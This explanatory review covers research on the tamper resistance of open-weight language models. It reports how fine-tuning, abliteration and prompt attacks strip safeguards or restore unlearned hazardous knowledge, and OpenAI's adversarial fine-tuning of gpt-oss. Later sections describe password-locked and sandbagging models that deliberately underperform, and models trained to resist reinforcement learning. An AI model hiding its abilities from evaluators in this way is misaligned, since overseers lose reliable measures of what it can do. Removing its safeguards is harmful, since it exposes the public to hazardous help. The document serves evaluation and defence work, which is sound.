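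Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated these tests with the developers' own code and published models. For TAR, they reran three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random seed, a number that determines chance elements such as the order of the training examples. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio to about 45%. In the reruns, each attack exceeded 60% at least once, close to the model's score before TAR. The published figures were honest measurements and fell within the range of the new results, but they came from runs that happened to go badly for the attacker.

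An attacker can retry a failed attack. If an attack works in two runs out of five, a single test will miss it 60% of the time, while five independent tests will all miss it only about 8% of the time. The RepNoise code turned off shuffling of the training data, so repeating the test would always give the same result. With shuffling on, the worst of five runs at two of the learning rates produced a model about as harmful as the undefended one.

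Qi and colleagues also found that TAR had mainly been stopping poorly set-up attacks. In some of the attacks it stopped, the first few steps of fine-tuning changed the weights so much that the model broke before it could relearn anything. Starting the training more gently avoided this, and using a popular training program made the attack even more reliable.

The format of the questions also affected the score. An early TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio when the evaluator read off which of the four letters it rated most likely. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and had people or GPT-4o read its full answers, it scored above 45%. TAR's developers had meanwhile released a corrected version, which no longer had this weakness but often produced gibberish when asked innocent questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored about 5% on GSM8K,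 a test of school mathematics, compared with 74% for the original model. On one benchmark of harmful requests unrelated to weapons, it complied with 32%, up from 22%.

These tests used only the kind of attack that the developers said they could resist. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues used abliteration and prefilling instead of fine-tuning, as the previous section describes. The models showed the same weakness on the other benchmarks they ran. On AdvBench, abliteration raised the share of harmful answers from 0% to 96% for the model with SEAM and from 4% to 62% for the model with TAR. A single abliteration setting, applied to every question, lowered the SEAM model's score on a general exam only from 63.0% to 61.5%, which would be well within the TamperBench cap.

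Kuo and colleagues then tried to close the gap by training a model to keep refusing after simulated abliteration. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this reduced the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning still succeeded about 77% of the time, the same as without the training. Adding TAR reduced the success rate of fine-tuning to 43% and left that of abliteration at 67%. Defences like these mostly protect against the attacks that their developers simulated during training.

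### The dispute over filtered training data

All these defences start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep the model from learning it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological threats filtered out. The filter first flags documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. The strictest version deletes all flagged documents, which removed about 8% of the main training documents. A milder version, used in the last phase of training, passes them to a small classifier that keeps those about harmless biology. The full two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

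O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 biology papers for two passes. The filtered models resisted for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly defeated those other defences but did not restore any of the filtered models' missing biology knowledge.

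Always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, so a model can look knowledgeable by spotting patterns in the options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare them.

In their own experiments, a filtered model could still use a passage that contained the answer. Fine-tuning combined with such a passage beat every defence they tried, including filtering together with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles how the model processes harmful text. The models were small, could not hold a conversation, and were weaker than other open models of their size. Multiple-choice questions are also only a rough measure of a model's ability to help with a weapon.

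Filtering training data may protect against tampering only when the goal is to keep a model from learning particular facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models whose developers had filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. They suspect that a model needs particular documents to learn a laboratory technique, but can pick up rudeness or a willingness to obey from almost any text.

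The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates the cost at around $200. O'Brien and colleagues call it "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning. They think the harder part for an attacker may be getting good data. The WMDP tests and datasets, which are deliberately fairly harmless, cost over $200,000 to make. Nobody knows how much dangerous data an attacker would need. The forum post's author also knew of no rigorous study of how resistance changes with model size.

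Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (October 2026) challenged the result itself in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that the number of steps an attack takes depends partly on how the developer happens to write down the model's weights, a choice unrelated to what the model knows. Domenic Rosati had earlier led the work on RepNoise.

Models that give identical answers can learn at different speeds during fine-tuning. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, q and k. Fine-tuning changes each weight in proportion to the size of the other, so a small step changes the product by an amount proportional to q² + k². If q is 4 and k is 1, the product is 4 and q² + k² is 17. Doubling q and halving k leaves the product at 4 but raises q² + k² to 64.25, so the same step changes the output almost four times as much. If both weights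 are 2, the product is still 4, but q² + k² is only 8.

Language models contain many such products, formed from query weights and key weights. In the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*, Rosati and colleagues multiplied all the query weights by a constant and divided the key weights by the same constant. This requires no data or training and leaves the models' answers unchanged. They then fine-tuned each model on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps, three times with different seeds, and set aside 100 questions for testing.

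| Model | Weights | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on the 100 test questions | Steps to reach 60% in training (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Original | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | Original | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | Rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | Rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling the filtered model's weights let it learn the training questions as well as the unfiltered model did. Rescaling the unfiltered model's weights in the other direction made it look more resistant than the filtered model, even though it was trained on all the dangerous text. Rosati and colleagues also give a general mathematical argument. They construct a toy model that holds no information about a task at release but still learns it perfectly in one step, because its inputs contain everything it needs. So proving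 that a developer removed the information does not by itself guarantee that an attacker will need many steps to restore it.

Rescaling is a serious problem for anyone who relies on step counts. A developer could rescale an ordinary model, report that it resists fine-tuning for twice as many steps, and release it, even though an attacker could undo the rescaling in a single pass over the weights.

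Filtering may still have some effect. Rosati and colleagues write at one point that the earlier results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", but their experiment does not support a claim that strong. They ran 293 steps on quiz questions and did not repeat the attack of 10,000 steps on scientific papers. They sped up the filtered model but not the unfiltered one, although by their own argument each model should be compared at its fastest. The rescaled filtered model still trailed by six points on the test questions, and with three runs and only 100 questions, that gap could be real or noise. They also used the full set of WMDP-Bio questions, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so some of what the models learned may have been test technique. In their discussion section, they make the narrower claim that removing information cannot certify resistance on its own but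 may still be useful.

*Deep Ignorance* gives good evidence that filtering can keep a small model from learning a body of facts, and that one strong fine-tuning attack did not easily restore them. It doesn't show how long the protection would last against an attacker who also rescales the weights. A direct test would be to run the long attack on both models, with each model's weights scaled so that it learns fastest, and score them on the cleaned-up questions.

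### Checking a claim of tamper resistance

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers describe safeguards the way certifiers describe safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating makes no promise about other tools or about the sixteenth minute. A reader can ask for the same precision when a report calls a model "tamper-resistant":

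- Which attacks does the claim cover? If the list contains only fine-tuning, the model may still fall to abliteration or prefilling in an afternoon.
- Did anyone combine attacks, or give the altered model documents to work from?
- How many settings did the testers try for each attack, and do they report the most harmful result? An average across settings mostly measures how many bad settings they included.
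- How many random seeds did they use? One run is too few. Five runs with the full range shown would have exposed the problems with TAR and RepNoise.
- How able was the model before the defence, after the defence and after the attack? All three figures should come from the same tests, and these should include harmless questions from the dangerous field.
- Can the scoring tell a refusal from a wrong answer, and a wrong answer from gibberish? Someone should have read a sample of the answers, in the format that users will see.
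- When did the safeguard fail? The report should show readings throughout the attack, with the closest spacing at the start.
- If the claim is a number of steps, does it hold after the attacker rescales the weights? The report should also give the cost in money, hours and data, since steps alone are easy to inflate.
- Was the tested model as large and capable as the one for release? Results from an eight-billion-parameter model are weak evidence about one a hundred times its size.
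- Has anyone outside the team tried to break it? Hossain and colleagues point out that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, far more than outside testers have confirmed.

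## What tampering results predict about attacks by prompt

The scores in the previous section measure what an attacker can do by changing a model's weights. For a closed model, evaluators also need to know whether those scores predict what an attacker can do with prompts. Che and colleagues studied this by attacking the same models in both ways and comparing the results.

### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

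Che and colleagues' 65 models all started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers used eight unlearning methods to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology and saved eight checkpoints at even intervals during each method's training, which produced 64 models. The other model was a version of TAR that TAR's developers had published.

They then ran 11 attacks on each model. Five used prompts. Two of these improved a string of tokens step by step, using the model's gradients to estimate how changing each token would affect the answer. A third assembled a string from plausible continuations, a fourth had another language model propose and revise the wording, and the fifth used a prompt that the researchers wrote by hand. The other six tampered with the model. One perturbed its embeddings, one perturbed the activations at an inner layer, one pruned it, and one fine-tuned it on encyclopedia articles.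 The last two fine-tuned it on biology papers, one with LoRA and the other by changing all the weights.

An attack succeeded if it raised the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the four-option biology test. Each attack had to use the same string, or the same altered model, for every question, because an attack tuned to a single question might push the model towards the right letter even if the model didn't know the answer.

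None of the unlearning methods included training against these prompt attacks, so Che and colleagues treated the attacks as stand-ins for ones that nobody has invented yet.

### The unlearning score

A model that had forgotten everything would score about 25% on WMDP-Bio, but it would also be useless. Che and colleagues therefore calculated an unlearning score, U, which subtracts any loss of general ability from the drop in hazardous knowledge:

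U = [(H₀ − H₁) − (G₀ − G₁)] / (H₀ − 0.25)

H is accuracy on WMDP-Bio and G is general ability, with subscript 0 for the original model and 1 for the unlearned one. The divisor is the most H can fall without the model doing worse than guessing, so perfect unlearning scores 1 and the original model scores 0. G is a weighted average of three tests. The multiple-choice exams MMLU and AGIEval count for a quarter each, and MT-Bench counts for half because it requires long answers and so also detects garbled writing.

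Representation rerouting (circuit breaking) did best, cutting hazardous-biology accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26. General ability was ¼(0.64) + ¼(0.41) + ½(0.78) = 0.65 before and ¼(0.61) + ¼(0.44) + ½(0.76) = 0.64 after, a loss of 0.01. The unlearning score is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 = 0.96. TAR cut biology accuracy almost as far, to 0.28, but general ability fell by 0.38, mainly because the model could barely write. The same calculation gives TAR a score of 0.09.

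The table shows the best checkpoint from each method. The three middle columns give accuracy on WMDP-Bio.

| Method | What it does to the model | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | Nothing | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting | Diverts activations on hazardous text away from their usual pattern | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
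| ELM | Trains it to write like someone ignorant of the field | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | Removes the parts of its activations that the field depends on most | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| RMU | Disturbs activations on hazardous text and preserves the rest | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | Turns activations on hazardous text into noise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | Applies RMU while perturbing the activations | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
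| Gradient difference | Trains for high error on hazardous text and low error elsewhere | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| TAR | Simulates fine-tuning attacks during training | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The unlearning score does not account for attacks. Representation rerouting has the highest score, but tampering brought the model back to 0.66, close to where it started. The best prompt attack reached only 0.28. A developer who ran only the five prompt attacks would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

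Fine-tuning restored accuracy very quickly. A single step on 64 extracts from harmless biology papers raised it by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Che and colleagues write that all their fine-tuning took at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but their appendix lists some runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples. This error barely weakens the conclusion, since the single-step result is more striking than the 16-step claim.

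### Which attacks predict which

To find out how much the 11 attacks had in common, Che and colleagues applied principal component analysis to a grid of results with a row for each of the 65 models and a column for each attack. The analysis looks for a few patterns that can be combined to reproduce the grid. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation. Attacks that exploited unrelated weaknesses would need many more, so Che and colleagues infer that the attacks work through related mechanisms. Some of the similarity may come from the models, because the 65 models come from only eight methods, and neighbouring checkpoints from the same method are likely to react to attacks in much the same way.

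The two attacks that fine-tuned models on biology papers had different results from the other nine. Results from the prompt attacks were closely correlated with each other (0.78 to 0.97). When milder tampering (perturbing embeddings or activations, pruning, or fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles) raised a model's accuracy a lot, prompt attacks tended to as well. An evaluator could therefore use the milder tampering attacks to rank models by how vulnerable they are to prompts.

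Fine-tuning on biology papers worked better as an upper bound on the success of prompt attacks. For each model, Che and colleagues compared the stronger of the two fine-tuning attacks with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models.

Team members affiliated with the UK AI Security Institute then ran one of the institute's proprietary prompt attacks and kept its workings secret from the rest of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. Correlations with the secret attack were also weaker, although those for pruning and for fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles held up. This comparison is the more informative of the two because a released model will also face attacks that its developer has never seen.

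Adding tampering results to those from prompt attacks modestly improves predictions of a model's worst result under any prompt attack. Che and colleagues fitted linear regressions that predicted this worst result from the model's results under a few attacks. They tested each regression on models from an unlearning method left out of the fitting. The best set of four prompt attacks gave a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual results. When the four could include tampering attacks, the correlation rose to 0.83. These figures may instead be R², the share of variation explained, because the appendix plots the same kind of comparison that way. On either reading, tampering explains another 6 to 10 percentage points of the variation.

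Che and colleagues think the experiment understates the benefit of tampering results. The two strongest prompt attacks were closely related, with a correlation of 0.88, so an evaluator who had run one could already predict the other quite well. A new attack might not be so closely related to any the evaluator had run. Tampering results helped predict only the worst case, and did not consistently improve predictions of how well prompt attacks would do on average.

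### Gaps in the ceiling

Che and colleagues call fine-tuning a "conservative" estimate to describe a pattern in their results. In their list of contributions, they mistakenly say that it over-estimates a model's "robustness", but their results show that it over-estimates vulnerability. Later papers have restated the pattern more strongly. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on the tampering study, write that fine-tuning attacks "establish an upper bound" on the success of other attacks, because changing the weights offers the most flexibility. But flexibility doesn't guarantee an upper bound, and the secret attack beat fine-tuning on five models. A fine-tuning run produces only one of a vast number of possible sets of weights, and that set may not show an ability that some prompt could bring out.

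The ceiling set by tampering was also far above most of the prompt results. In the table, the best tampering attack beats the best prompt attack by 7 to 40 points, and it restored accuracy to between 0.57 and 0.71 for every method except TAR. No prompt is likely to raise a model's accuracy far above its level before unlearning, so prompts were unlikely to exceed a ceiling that close to the original 0.70. The ceiling also doesn't help much in choosing between methods, because tampering restored nearly all the lost accuracy in both the ELM model and the one with representation rerouting, while prompts recovered 14 points from the first and only 2 from the second.

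The developer of a closed model would most like to argue the reverse, that if fine-tuning fails, prompts will too. The experiment hardly tested that argument, because the only model that resisted fine-tuning, TAR, could hardly write. Only one of nine fine-tuning runs raised TAR's accuracy by more than ten points. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a similar pattern in 11 unlearned versions of the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B. Two versions, one made with RMU and the other with a variant of it, regained 27 and 30 points after modest retraining. The versions that recovered little had either barely changed during unlearning or already lost their general ability.

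Che and colleagues also repeated their experiment with refusals, measuring compliance with harmful requests in nine published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight refusal-trained and one uncensored. Fine-tuning produced more compliance than the best of the five prompt attacks on all eight refusal-trained models, but not on the uncensored model, which had few refusals to remove. No clear correlation appeared, though nine models are too few to establish one. Three patterns explained 96% of the variation, but this is less impressive than the 89% for the larger set because nine models can produce at most eight patterns.

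Tampering did not set a ceiling for Cascade, a proprietary attack from the security company Haize Labs that spreads its attempt over several turns of a conversation. The other prompt attacks used only one turn. Models that were more vulnerable to tampering also tended to be more vulnerable to Cascade, but tampering was not generally the stronger attack. This is a serious gap because a determined user of a closed model can also use several turns. However, the fine-tuning in this part of the study was light, with at most 64 training examples. Hossain and colleagues later based their own harmful fine-tuning on the same method but used 1,350 examples, which might have been enough to beat Cascade. An evaluator who wants to use fine-tuning as a ceiling should therefore keep increasing the training budget until the result stops rising.

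The predictions carried over poorly to a different biology test, the AI Security Institute's own. The unlearned models' scores on that test had a correlation of 0.64 with their WMDP-Bio scores. After allowing for that relationship, Che and colleagues found that a model's response to most kinds of tampering predicted little about its score on the institute's test. A model that regains the ability to answer WMDP-Bio questions after fine-tuning may not have regained the ability to do other work in biology.

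All these models are versions of one small model. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) offers some support from another small model, Yi-6B. Retraining restored what Yi-6B had apparently forgotten, while prompt attacks, jailbreaks, hints in the prompt and compression did not. The attacks rank in the same order as in most of Che and colleagues' results, but this comparison covers only one unlearning set-up.

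### Revealing an ability or teaching it

The inference from tampering to prompts fails if the biology papers taught the model the answers instead of uncovering them.

The best tampering attack raised the original model's accuracy by one percentage point, from 0.70 to 0.71, compared with 40 points for the model with representation rerouting. The attack therefore probably restored knowledge in the unlearned model rather than teaching it new material. This evidence is only partial because the original model already answered most of the questions correctly and had less room to improve.

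*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a better control. Suppose a developer makes the lock model forget the years in which 200 different locks went on sale. An evaluator retrains it on 160 of the years and asks it for the other 40. Knowing that one lock came out in 1931 doesn't help to date another, so any correct answers beyond lucky guesses must come from information still in the weights.

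Deeb and Roger did this with Llama 3 8B and several sets of facts, including the years of major events in the twentieth century. They split each set into five parts of 157 questions, retrained the unlearned model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. They also retrained the original model on the same four parts, and divided the unlearned model's accuracy by the original's. The division largely cancels out any benefit that both models get from practice with the quiz format. For facts from pre-training, unlearned models that had lost little general ability recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy, so the unlearning had mostly hidden the facts and left them in the weights.

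They also warn against testing unlearning on facts the model learned in a late round of fine-tuning. Such tests may make unlearning look more robust than it would be for knowledge from pre-training, which is what developers usually want to remove.

If learning some of the facts in a test helps a model answer questions about the others, an evaluator can easily mistake new learning for recovery. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on quiz questions about invented authors. Its accuracy then rose on questions about other invented authors, even though it predated the quiz and could not have known the answers. The questions must have shared patterns that helped the model guess. In a test of unlearning, the same rise would have looked like recovered knowledge.

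An attack prompt can also give a model information it lacked. Feng and colleagues consider an attack that searches for a string of 100 tokens to put in front of every question. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the string can carry 100 × log₂(32,000), or about 1,500 bits. Recording the answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions takes 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or about 1,430 bits. The string could therefore hold enough answers to explain the 55% accuracy that earlier researchers reached with such an attack.

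Feng and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether a string with room for the answers actually contains them. They trained a copy of a small Llama model on the WMDP-Bio test until it had memorised much of it, then searched for a string that worked well on that copy. When they put the string in front of the questions, the ordinary model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. As with TAR, the result also depended on the scoring method. One such attack reached 53.9% when they scored the letter to which the model gave the highest probability, but only 26.3% when they scored the answers it wrote out.

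When evaluators compare prompts with tampering, both attacks can therefore teach the model something new. Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators set and publish a limit on how much information an attack may add, and report results in several answer formats.

### Abilities that a model hides

The strictest way to test the inference is to build a model that shows an ability only when given a prompt the evaluator will never guess. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Because the researchers know the password, they can measure how much ability is hidden. They then try to recover that ability without the password.

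Fine-tuning usually recovered abilities that had been hidden behind a password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Training on one subject often unlocked others too, even when each had its own password.

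The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, the locked model often stayed well short of its full ability, no matter how many they supplied. They point out that this weakens the conclusions of an evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers it produces itself. This often worked, but it failed when the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

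*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several ways of recovering hidden abilities. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that, in this comparison, both prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden ability, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Steering, which adds a fixed change to the activations, failed.

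The UK AI Security Institute tried the idea on larger models and included harmless ones for comparison. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team of researchers prepared five models, two of which secretly underperformed on some tests, a behaviour known as sandbagging. Both sandbagging models were built on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The other team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

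Without training the models, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. Prompting misled them badly because one of the sandbagging models, Cedar, improved less with new prompts than some of the harmless models did. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question then raised Cedar's performance above the level it reached with its password, and the team identified it. They ran out of time to try this on tasks that involve tools, so they missed the other sandbagging model, Oak. When Taylor and colleagues tried it on such tasks after the game, Oak's score on a set of hacking puzzles rose by 35 points.

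Its password raised that score by only 13 points. Fine-tuning had apparently added about 22 points that the password did not unlock, although another prompt might have unlocked more. One of the harmless models also gained ten points on science questions after the same kind of training. For the developer of a closed model, this is further evidence that tampering results set only a loose upper bound on what prompts can elicit, this time from a model almost nine times the size of those that Che and colleagues used. A large rise after fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model had hidden capabilities, and a poor measure of their extent.

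The type of fine-tuning also mattered. Training the two sandbagging models to stop refusing recovered none of their hidden ability. Training on a different task helped with Cedar, which underperformed on many tests, but it doesn't work on a model that underperforms on only one. An evaluator who only removes a model's refusals could therefore miss an ability that the model conceals by giving wrong answers. To find it, the evaluator needs at least one correct answer to the kind of question on the test.

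Work from 2026 has mostly confirmed that fine-tuning is the strongest method. Le and colleagues tried to match it by editing activations alone, in 11 password-locked models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations when it answered honestly and when it underperformed, and found the direction in which the two differed. In one small model, the underperforming state was at −28 along this direction and the honest state at +68. Moving the activations towards the honest state had little effect on accuracy until around +30, about 60% of the way, after which accuracy rose steeply. Setting the value to zero recovered only 26% of the hidden ability, because zero is below that threshold. Setting it to the honest value recovered nearly all of the ability, and did about as well as fine-tuning on all 11 models.

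This might explain why steering had failed before. Le and colleagues also ran their method on three of the models that Hofstätter and others had published, and recovered 99%, 94% and 44% of the hidden ability. But they got the honest activations by running their locked models with the password, which an evaluator of a real model wouldn't have. They suggest that a few examples of honest behaviour could replace the password. The method also failed on a model whose developers had added circuit breaking, because later layers disrupted the activations again after each edit. Le and colleagues still regard fine-tuning as the most reliable method that works on the weights, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted.

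Reinforcement learning is less dependable if a model holds back during training. Jang, Falck and colleagues (*Exploration Hacking*, 2026) trained models with 14 billion parameters to hold back this way. Some resisted reinforcement learning but quickly regained the withheld ability when fine-tuned on good examples.

Researchers built all these models to underperform, and Greenblatt and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues both caution that a password lock may be easier to undo than underperformance that arises by itself. In a small experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning. The need for good examples may be the harder limit, because if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of every person and every other available model, nobody can write the correct answers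 that would bring it out.

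## A release tested this way: OpenAI's gpt-oss

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before releasing them, OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking. Its account is the fullest public record of a tampering evaluation that informed a release decision.

The scores are now out of date. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was well short of OpenAI's danger threshold for cyberattacks. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI also found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier.

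### What OpenAI wanted to know

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, sets a threshold called "High". In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI tested the version of gpt-oss-120b it planned to release and found it below High in all three categories that the policy tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. When testers added known jailbreaks to harmful requests, 98% to 99% of the model's answers were safe.

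Those results describe the model before any changes, but anyone could modify it once it was published. OpenAI therefore also asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High in biology or cybersecurity, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in hazardous biology.

Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker described earlier, an expert with millions of dollars to spend who could not train such a model from scratch. Few real attackers could match the reinforcement-learning software they used, which OpenAI also uses to train its reasoning models. They did not fine-tune the model for self-improvement, because they thought it was far below the High threshold in that area and that a little more training would not bring it much closer.

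### Biology

To remove the refusals, Wallace and colleagues rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. With only mild tuning of the settings, refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. One extra round of training defeated safeguards that had withstood almost every jailbreak in the prompt tests.

OpenAI then trained a version of gpt-oss to be more skilled in biology. The model learned to search the web while reasoning and was rewarded for correct answers to biology questions from public and in-house collections. Early experiments had shown that it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI also used o3 to insert mistakes into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

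The table shows this version's results on OpenAI's four biology tests. The open rivals are DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | What it asks | Expert score | Tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on things that people usually learn only by working in the field | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | About equal | Similar to Kimi K2 |
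| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference from any of the three |
| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a published protocol | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the mistake in an unpublished protocol | 36% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

OpenAI's documents give different results for the first row. Wallace and colleagues put the tuned model one point above o3, while the model card lists o3 as the best model on that test. The two documents used different checkpoints, which may explain the difference. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* puts the tuned model 1.2 points below o3. The confidence intervals on some of these tests are several points wide, so it is safest to treat the two models as tied.

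SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, tested the tuned model on four of its own question sets. On average, the model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. SecureBio also tried design tasks, tasks for agents and manual red-teaming, and judged that the tuned model was less reliable than o3 and produced less in-depth work.

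Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing the model's refusals and to its use of a browser. An attacker with much less money than the one in their study could probably have achieved much of the same improvement, because other researchers had already stripped the refusals from many open models, and gpt-oss could use a browser when it shipped.

OpenAI had also tried to limit what the model learned by filtering hazardous biology text out of the pre-training data and cutting several biology datasets by about half. To test whether this had helped, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without these changes. After they removed o4-mini's refusals in the same way, the two models did about equally well in biology, which suggests the changes had little effect.

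Halving a dataset is much milder than deleting every suspicious document, because the model still trains on the other half. This may explain the apparent conflict with the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, in which filtering left small models with little knowledge of the same field. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work, but that its success may depend on how a developer does it. They add that model cards often omit how much data the developer removed, which makes such comparisons difficult.

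### Cybersecurity

For hacking, Wallace and colleagues gave the model a terminal to run commands and standard security tools. They trained it on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

After the training, the model scored slightly higher on professional challenges, but still within the confidence interval of the original model's score. The tuned version scored three points below o3, according to the model card.

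A harder test used five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model had to plan and carry out an attack from start to finish. No model completed any of them without hints. According to the model card, none did so even with hints, whereas Wallace and colleagues report scores of zero "unless they were given hints". The ranges are simpler than a real company's network, and a human professional could probably complete all five.

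Removing refusals and letting the model browse the web had helped most in biology, but they were of little use on the hacking tests. The original model never refused on those tests. The tuned model did not try the browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in those skills before tampering with it.

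Wallace and colleagues tried other ways to raise the score, including training on another model's successful attempts and having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps. None added more than four points. They also estimated what an attacker could gain by retrying, with the formula

share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat the same failures. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, but if α is 0.5, a hundred attempts are equivalent to only ten independent ones. They fitted the formula to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code in private could perhaps make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk detection long before then.

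### How the results entered the decision

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, even after strong fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues write that their results "contributed to" the decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI had two reasons to release gpt-oss. The tuned model was generally no better than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. Rival open models were close behind, so publishing gpt-oss would give attackers little they could not already download. OpenAI gave this marginal risk more weight than in its earlier releases because it could do almost nothing about misuse once the weights were out.

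### How well the reasoning holds

The comparison with o3 is only as reliable as OpenAI's judgement that o3 fell below the High threshold, and METR describes o3 as near that threshold. The model had beaten the expert baselines on three of the four biology tests that OpenAI used at the time, falling short only on ProtocolQA. Less than three weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI published a report on ChatGPT Agent, which it was treating as High in biology. The threshold therefore lay somewhere between o3 and ChatGPT Agent, but OpenAI has not published its criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how close the tuned gpt-oss came to it.

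A lot therefore depended on one skill, finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues trained the model specifically for this, and it still fell short of the experts on both tests. This is probably the best evidence in the study that gpt-oss was below High. The evidence would be stronger with better training data, because the mistakes o3 inserted may be easier to find than those that spoil real experiments.

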